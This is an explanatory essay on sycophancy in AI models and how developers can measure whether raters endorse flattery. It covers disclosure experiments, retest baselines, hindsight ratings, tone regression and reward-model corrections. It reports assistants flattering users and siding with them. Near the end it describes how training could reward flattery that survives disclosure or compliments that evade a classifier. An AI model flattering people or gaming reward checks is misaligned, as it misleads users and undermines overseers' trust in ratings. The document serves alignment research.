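People don't usually say they want flattery from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they expected from AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem. Participants valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI.

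People chose differently after trying sycophantic AI. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people each discussed a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. After three turns with each, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic version, against 33.3% expected by chance. Compared with people who chose another version, they were more likely to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

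This preference is real but not informed. Participants saw only the labels A, B and C, and nobody told them that one of the three would side with them whatever they said. They could compare the conversations, which most users can't do, but the reason many of them gave may depend on a mistake, because an assistant that agrees with everything can seem to understand a person without doing so. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether telling people how each version behaves would change their choices.

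Participants also chose without knowing about any long-term effects. In a separate three-week study by the same researchers, people who used a sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Someone deciding whether to rely on flattery for months would probably want to know this, but the endorsement test as stated wouldn't include it, because the test covers only how the rating arose.

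People's demand for flattery has limits even when it isn't labeled as flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people work through decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot, which already offered 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, and others to a version made more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with the preference for the affirming version of GPT-4o, which was compared with neutral or challenging versions. People may like some validation but dislike more of it, and they may want less when making a decision than when upset.

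The Reddit study comes closer to informed endorsement, because its users were discussing ChatGPT's agreeable manner and knew about it at least in general. About 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% was negative, based on a rough count of emotional words in more than 140,000 comments and the posts they answered. Defenders included people dealing with trauma or isolation. One self-described mental health practitioner valued replies that recognised how much courage it took to seek help. Another user cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's principle of "unconditional positive regard".

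Some of these users were probably endorsing validation that contained no false claim. Asking for help can take courage, and saying so isn't flattery. Others endorsed flattery itself. When an article described a woman who found ChatGPT helpful during a divorce although it only flattered her, one user replied that this seemed to be exactly what she needed. This was a stranger's endorsement, so it doesn't show what the woman herself would have said if someone had explained the flattery to her.

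### Three positions on the novelist's rating

Suppose the developer asks the novelist for separate scores. The novelist gives the assistant 7 for encouragement and 6 for the accuracy of its opinion of the pages, and stands by both. There are three main views about what the developer should do with these scores.

Endorsement and need are strong reasons to let the novelist have the praise, and perhaps to leave the son alone with his belief. But they are poor reasons to treat the 6 as legitimate, because neither can make a dull page gripping. The novelist knew what they were asking for, asked in advance and will suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. Christman argued, against lists of forbidden influences, that a person can autonomously want their choices formed in an unusual way. In what some philosophers call the "vital lie" tradition, self-deception can also protect people from truths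 that would make life unlivable.

Christman's ban on self-deception applies directly to ratings and disqualifies any that rest on it. If the novelist's wish to have written something good guides their reflection, the verdict reflects that wish instead of their standards. Some philosophers add that self-deception weakens people's ability to examine themselves and change, or that it fails to respect what they value. The novelist presumably cares about good prose, and deceiving themselves about their own prose could leave the book worse.

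This view is right about the 6, but if positive illusions are as common as Taylor and Brown thought, a strict ban would throw out a large share of all ratings. The view also depends on diagnosing self-deception, which developers can't do reliably, and philosophers can't agree on how to define it.

**Endorsement can support a rating of comfort but not a rating of accuracy.** On this view, the developer keeps the 7 because the novelist is the best judge of whether the praise kept them writing. The developer then checks the assistant's opinion of the pages in some other way. The placebo trials fit this view fairly well. Patients who knew about the placebo could still report feeling better, but their reports didn't show that they had fewer headaches. Similarly, the person with the fast watch can say that it makes them punctual, but they shouldn't use it to record the time of an accident.

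The table applies each view to three versions of the novelist.

| The novelist | Endorsement makes it legitimate | Self-deception disqualifies it | Comfort but not accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the praise as a pep talk and doesn't believe it | Keep both scores | Keep both scores | Keep encouragement, check accuracy separately |
| Believes the praise, and avoids a frank friend | Keep both scores | Discard both scores | Keep encouragement, check accuracy separately |
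| Believes the praise, and admits to avoiding the evidence | Keep both scores | Keep both scores, since this is wilful ignorance | Keep encouragement, check accuracy separately |

Separating comfort from accuracy gives the same instruction in every row, so the developer doesn't have to work out what the novelist secretly believes. This view is the most defensible of the three. It also suits the patient, who can truthfully rate a hopeful explanation as comforting while a doctor checks whether it is correct. Hope needn't prevent the patient from preparing for the worst. Amélie Rorty describes a self-deceiving cancer specialist who believes she doesn't have cancer, but who draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters.

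The main difficulty is that comfort sometimes depends on accuracy. The son feels better because he thinks his mother forgave him. If he learned that the assistant would have found forgiveness in any letters, the comfort would probably disappear, and he might feel betrayed. His score of 7 for comfort correctly records how he felt that evening. Whether it should count in favour of the reply depends on whether he would want comfort of that kind, and his enjoying it doesn't show that he would. The ban on self-deception is still useful here, because an endorsement he could give only by avoiding the letters is weak evidence of what he wants.

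The novelist did answer the question, by asking for praise regardless of how good the pages were. The reward model's input includes that request, so a high score for encouragement can teach an assistant to encourage people who ask for it, without teaching it to flatter a writer who wants to know whether a draft is ready for an editor. The son asked an ordinary question about what some letters meant. Training on his 7 would teach the assistant to answer such questions with whatever people hope to hear.

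## Measuring endorsement when ratings are collected

When a writer gives a review a 6, the advice might deserve a 4, with a compliment adding two points, or it might deserve a 7, with a headache taking one off. To apply the endorsement test, a developer needs to know what the writer would have given the review without the compliment, and what they would give it after learning about the compliment's effect. The developer can't work out either rating from the 6 alone. They can ask for the informed rating, but even the writer can only guess at the other, because they have already read the review with the compliment in it. Developers therefore have to estimate the rating without the compliment by changing what raters see or know and comparing the results.

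### Pairs that differ only in praise

The most direct way to measure the effect of praise is to take one answer, make a copy with a compliment added, and ask raters to choose between the two. If the compliment made no difference, raters would split about evenly, so 50% is the neutral point. The developer should decide at random which version appears on the left. Somebody should also check the copies, because an AI model told to add a compliment may soften the advice too.

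Raters need to judge answers about their own work. A paid rater who compares two reviews of a stranger's story may notice that one is kinder, but isn't flattered by it. Seeing both versions side by side also makes the compliment stand out more than it would in ordinary use, where people usually see one answer. A developer could instead give each rater one version, chosen at random, and compare the average scores. This is more realistic but requires more raters, because some people score more generously than others.

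A compliment can also carry information. "You have a rare gift for dialogue" suggests that the dialogue should stay, and a writer might reasonably prefer the review for that reason. A third version with the same information and less warmth, such as "The dialogue works, so keep it", would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of the warmth. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use a similar check when a model agrees with a user, since the agreement may be sincere. They remove the user's stated opinion from the prompt, have the model answer again, and see whether the substance changes.

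### Re-rating and the need for a baseline

Paired answers measure how much praise changes raters' choices, but not whether raters approve of that influence. To test for approval, a developer can explain the compliment's effect and ask raters to choose from the same pair again. However, many raters would change their choices even without the explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people score near-identical items differently in two public collections of ratings on 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If a developer had explained something about the reply between the 100 and the 10, the drop would have looked as if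 the explanation had completely changed the rater's mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which identical prompts and replies got very different scores. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to raters forming a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

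These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. Filtering for consistency would be a poor way to find endorsed ratings, because a rater who is swayed by flattery every time is still consistent.

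A better use of their finding is to include a retest baseline, a group that rates the same answers again after the same delay but learns nothing new. When raters choose again, the page should show both answers but not their earlier choice. In Wu's experiment, people who saw one answer labelled as their choice rarely objected, even when the label was wrong, so a reminder of the first choice could easily influence the second.

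### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer shows each of many writers two reviews of their own story. The advice is identical, but one review also contains a compliment. At first, 70% choose the review with the compliment, which is 20 points above an even split. The developer then randomly assigns the writers to three groups, and everyone chooses again. One group learns nothing new. Another reads that typefaces can affect how people judge a text, which is irrelevant because both reviews use the same typeface. The last group reads that the compliment made people more likely to choose the review containing it.

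Random assignment matters because writers who volunteered to read an explanation might already be more suspicious of praise than other writers. When writers are assigned at random, differences between the groups beyond chance come from the messages.

In the group that learns nothing, 66% choose the praised review the second time. The compliment may have lost its novelty, or some writers may have stopped paying attention. If a fifth of the writers chose at random, that alone would lower the share from 70% to 66%. In the typeface group, 64% choose the praised review. Any message might make people read more carefully or suspect that they got something wrong, and this group shows how large that effect is. Among writers who learn about the compliment, 52% choose the praised review.

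The 52% should therefore be compared with 64%, not 70%. Without the information about praise, the praised review would still have been 14 points above neutral, and disclosure removed 12 of those points. W, the share of the effect that raters withdraw, is 12/14, or about 0.86. A developer with no control groups would have credited disclosure with 18 of the original 20 points, or 0.9. The two estimates are close here, but the gap can be much larger. If the share had fallen to 56% with no message and 54% with the typeface message, the same 52% would mean that disclosure had removed only 2 of 4 points, or 0.5.

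These estimates also need many writers. With 400 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 12 points would run from about 5 to 19. Reliably telling the 66% from the 64% would take nearly 9,000 in each group. A developer with a smaller study couldn't say that the typeface message had any effect.

Group averages can also hide people who move in opposite directions. The table shows one set of switches, per 100 writers, that would produce the same results.

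| Message before the second choice | Gave up the praised review | Switched to the praised review | Chose the praised review the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 66 |
| Typeface | 14 | 8 | 64 |
| Compliment | 30 | 12 | 52 |

Compared with the typeface message, learning about the compliment led 16 more writers to give up the praised review and four more to switch to it. Those four may have decided that encouragement deserves credit, but the net change of 12 points doesn't show them. Of the 30 writers who gave up the praised review, about 14 would probably have done so without the disclosure, and the developer can't tell which ones. A result of exactly 50% could mean either that no writers care about compliments or that half want them and half dislike them.

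The last two points above neutral may reflect endorsement, persistence or chance. To distinguish endorsement from persistence, the developer would have to ask each writer how much a compliment should count and how much they think it affected them.

### Rating later, and rating with hindsight

A developer can also wait for an influence to wear off and then ask for a second rating, instead of explaining the influence to the rater. This suits moods better than flattery, but it works only if the rater's circumstances have changed by then. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that months of distressing work can shift raters' preferences, a rater still doing that work a week later may give the same distorted answer. They suggest recording how long people have been working, when they take breaks and how much disturbing material they have recently seen, because data sets don't usually include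 information about a rater's state. A developer could then compare the same person's ratings after a hard session and after a break.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried delayed rating with eight people who used AI assistants in their daily lives for two weeks. A browser extension prompted them to rate a conversation, on a topic such as travel or homework, right after it ended and again when they opened an email that seemed related. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust in the answer changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. The overall fall was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant change among the five qualities they analysed, so it could easily be a chance result.

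Interviews suggested that people changed their minds for reasons besides the passage of time. One participant, relying on an assistant's answer, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer existed. Another became warier of affirming answers because the repeated surveys drew attention to them. A delayed rating can therefore reflect new facts or the effect of being surveyed, as well as a faded mood. Randomly assigning people to different delays, and showing some of them a disclosure, would help separate these effects.

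*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, deliberately gives raters new facts. In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates shopping advice straight after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. In RLHS, the rating comes after an AI model simulates what the user buys and whether it meets their needs. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

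The researchers trained one version of a small model, Llama-3-8B, on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. An AI model simulated the raters in training, but 200 people tested the trained models. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. People rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

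| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, although one assistant was much worse for its users. That is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings for such advice. But the users only learned how the advice turned out, not what had caused their ratings. Someone who finds out that their new television isn't 8K will lower the score whether the assistant flattered them, sounded confident or made a false claim. If flattery leads someone to buy a suitable television, they will keep the score and never learn about the flattery.

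Hindsight is therefore better for checking whether advice was good, while disclosure is better for finding out whether a feeling should count. If an editor rejects the writer's story, the writer may mark down the review that praised it, even though they wanted encouragement at the time. A developer who needs to know both could use four groups of raters, telling one the outcome, one the causes of their ratings, one both and one neither.

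### Asking raters beforehand

Before raters read any reviews, the developer can ask them whether a compliment should raise a review's score. Developers seldom ask this. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, biases such as sycophancy often have causes that are not among the criteria developers think to give raters.

Suppose 20 out of 100 writers say beforehand that a compliment should count in a review's favour, and 80 say it should make no difference. When they compare two reviews that differ only in a compliment, the 20 should choose the one with the compliment. The other 80 have no reason to prefer either, so about 40 of them should choose it by chance. The writers' stated policies predict that 60% will choose it. If 70% do, the policies don't explain the extra ten points. The developer can find this influence, which the writers reject,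 without disclosing anything to them.

Asking the question may draw attention to praise and change the choices that follow. A developer could ask weeks earlier, among questions about other features, or ask only a random half of the writers and check whether the two halves choose differently. A harder problem is that many people would rather give the respectable answer, that they want accuracy, than admit they enjoy compliments.

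Developers can also tell raters which influences to count. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) trained people to compare clips of a vehicle collecting rewards in a simple game. Some learned to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and others the one with better decisions. The training brought their choices close to the rule they had learned. In a follow-up, however, people who had learned one of the rules didn't follow it in a new kind of task, perhaps because the training had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices in some cases. Similar training might teach raters to ignore compliments, but their ratings would show that they had followed the developer's rule, not that they agreed with it.

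Raters may also guess what the developer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it desirable behaviour. A writer who reads that a compliment affected their choice may conclude that a good rater would reject it. The typeface message controls for only part of this, because it doesn't suggest that the writer did anything embarrassing. The developer could word the same disclosure more harshly for one group and more kindly for another. If the results depend heavily on the wording, they are weak evidence of what the writers think of compliments.

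### Removing tone statistically

A developer can also try to remove the effect of praise without asking raters anything. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, describe Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a method that does this for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. An AI model classifies the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive, and the method also counts emojis. A regression then estimates how much of each chatbot's success comes from these features and how much from everything else. In simplified form:

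P(A beats B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + g × (t(A) − t(B)))

Here q is a chatbot's quality, t is the tone of its answer and g is the effect of tone on votes. Ranking chatbots by q alone estimates how they would compare if their tone were the same. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone moved expressive models such as Grok-3 down and the more subdued Claude 3.7 up.

The method takes little extra work because it uses existing votes. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is observational, and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. For example, an assistant may sound more cheerful when it has solved a problem than when it has failed. A regression that can't measure this difference in quality will attribute some of its effect to tone and then remove it. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in praise avoids this problem.

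The regression also doesn't distinguish a tone that users wanted from one they would disown. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Adjusting for tone would lower the score of an assistant that did what they asked. The regression estimates the size of an influence, but only the raters can say whether it should count.

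Tone may be the wrong feature to remove. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, ratings depended on whether the assistant took the participant's side, not on how warmly it spoke. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three large collections of ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

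The exceptions depended on how the ratings were collected. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries to study differences in values. Removing all agreement from the Chatbot Arena data would also discard the support that correct users deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking valid and invalid claims separately, and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting.

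Other methods try to remove the bias from the reward model itself. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) both test this by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training answers. In the first test, an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Methods that train the model to ignore the phrase do better, but a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than a compliment an assistant has tailored to someone's story.

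*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a broader correction, which removes the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. After this correction, one reward model gave up a correct judgment to side with the user 16% of the time on one set of questions, down from 36.5%. Another model, on a different set, did so 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%.

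### Dropping, reweighting or replacing ratings

Once raters have chosen again, the developer has to decide which ratings to train on. In the invented example, dropping the ratings of everyone who changed their mind has almost no effect. Of every 100 writers who learned about the compliment, 40 chose the praised review both times and 18 chose the plain one both times. Among these 58, 69% prefer the praised review, compared with 70% originally. Dropping the ratings removes the people who objected from the sample, as happens when writers withdraw their data.

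The table compares four rules. Its last column uses the same ideal training as the job application letter example, with an assistant that starts out giving both kinds of review equally often.

| Rule | Preference for praise in the training data | How often the trained assistant gives praise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first choices | 70% | 97% |
| Drop writers who changed their minds | 69% | 96% |
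| Remove only the 12 points due to disclosure | 58% | 78% |
| Replace first choices with informed second choices | 52% | 58% |

Replacing the ratings removes more than disclosure accounts for, because it also removes the six points that disappeared in the typeface group. Developers who trust second thoughts in general may want that, but 58% is the better target for correcting only what writers disowned.

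Developers can do this by reweighting votes, which doesn't require every writer to choose twice. Counting each vote for a review that contains a compliment as 0.59 of a vote lowers the share for such reviews from 70% to 58%. A developer could estimate this weight from a sample and apply it to similar comparisons. But in ordinary data, a review with a compliment may win because its advice is better, and the lower weight would also reduce the credit for that advice. It is safer to correct the reward for the compliment itself, which in the example means subtracting about 0.52 from the reward of a review that contains one.

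The reward model by Gaebler and colleagues makes this kind of correction possible. They turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, used an AI model to score answers on 89 of them, and made the reward a weighted sum of the scores. When they estimated the weights from rankings by the model Gemma 3, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution that guided the rankings discourages it. Because the weight was visible, they could replace it with a penalty. The trained models' opinions of a text then depended much less on whether the user said they liked it, even for kinds of text outside the training data. Gaebler and colleagues don't say how large such a penalty should be, and re-ratings after disclosure would be one way to set it.

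A small set of endorsed ratings could also help find suspect ones in a larger collection. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each training rating worsens a reward model's performance on a set of trusted examples. For sycophancy, they needed only 171 trusted examples, in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. In one check on real data, people agreed that only 47 of 100 flagged ratings were wrong, so it would be better to send flagged ratings back to raters than to drop them all.

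Developers can't rely on the usual accuracy score to check whether a correction has worked. Wu found that reversing a random 10% of the ratings used to train a reward model lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. If the ratings used for testing contain the same bias, accuracy may even fall when the correction works. Testing the reward model on pairs of responses that differ only in praise would be more informative.

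Correcting the ratings may not be enough either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang (2026) tested three openly documented models at each stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before training on preferences began. In the ideal case, ratings that are neutral about flattery leave its frequency unchanged, so an assistant that starts out flattering people 80% of the time would still do so 80% of the time. To reduce flattery, the developer would have to penalise it or change the earlier training data.

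### Costs and AI judges

Re-rating at least doubles the work for each comparison and requires people to read explanations. Detecting small effects also requires large groups. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each version of their warning-label experiment to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Following people over time costs still more. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid participants $40 to $100 each, or about $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings, although this also covered daily diaries.

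Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection about cost by suggesting that developers repeat only a small subset of items. This would work for endorsement too, provided the subset covers different kinds of praise and users. Patients asking about a scan may not share writers' views about compliments on early drafts.

AI judges would be much cheaper than human raters, and mood wouldn't affect their ratings. They are useful for finding compliments in answers and making copies with the compliments removed. But they can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophancy. They then trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with suppressing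 them.

Asking an AI judge to reconsider may not measure a stable opinion either. When Wu falsely told the model DeepSeek-R1 that it had chosen the other answer, the model accepted this 1.5% of the time if its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time if the conversation contained only its choice. The model seems to have relied on rereading its own reasoning to reject the false claim.

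Even a reliable AI judge could only predict whether a writer would endorse a compliment's effect. A developer could test those predictions against real writers' answers and use them where they prove accurate, but an untested prediction shouldn't count as the writer's endorsement.

### Flattery that survives disclosure

If developers train assistants on the ratings people give after disclosure, the assistants may learn the kinds of flattery that people don't correct for. Suppose a gushing compliment and a specific one each add two points to a review. When writers learn this, they take back both points for the gushing compliment but only half a point for the specific one. Training on the informed scores will then favour specific compliments like "The way your narrator withholds her father's name shows real control," which sound like expert criticism even though an assistant can write something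 similar about almost any story.

Some of this change would be welcome, because specific praise can help a writer revise, but the scores don't distinguish informative praise from praise that only sounds informed. As specific praise replaced gushing praise, W would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the developer might conclude that writers had come to approve of the assistant's praise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Using informed ratings as the reward changes which answers receive high rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that those answers are free of flattery.

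An assistant could also learn to avoid having its compliments disclosed. Somebody, or more likely an AI classifier, has to notice a compliment before the developer can tell the writer about it. Training would therefore favour compliments that the classifier misses, including ones that look like reasoning. Gaebler and colleagues similarly warn that any behaviour left out of their criteria could become a new way to earn reward.

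It is therefore safer to use endorsement mainly to audit an assistant, with disclosures and writers that played no part in its training. Even an audit becomes less reliable if the developer keeps releasing whichever version does best on it. The developer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's wording, such as the simulated outcomes in RLHS, which are unaffected by what the assistant told the user. For example, other readers could score the advice with the compliment removed. If writers' informed ratings keep rising while those readers' scores stay the same, the assistant may only have learned to give compliments that raise ratings even after disclosure.
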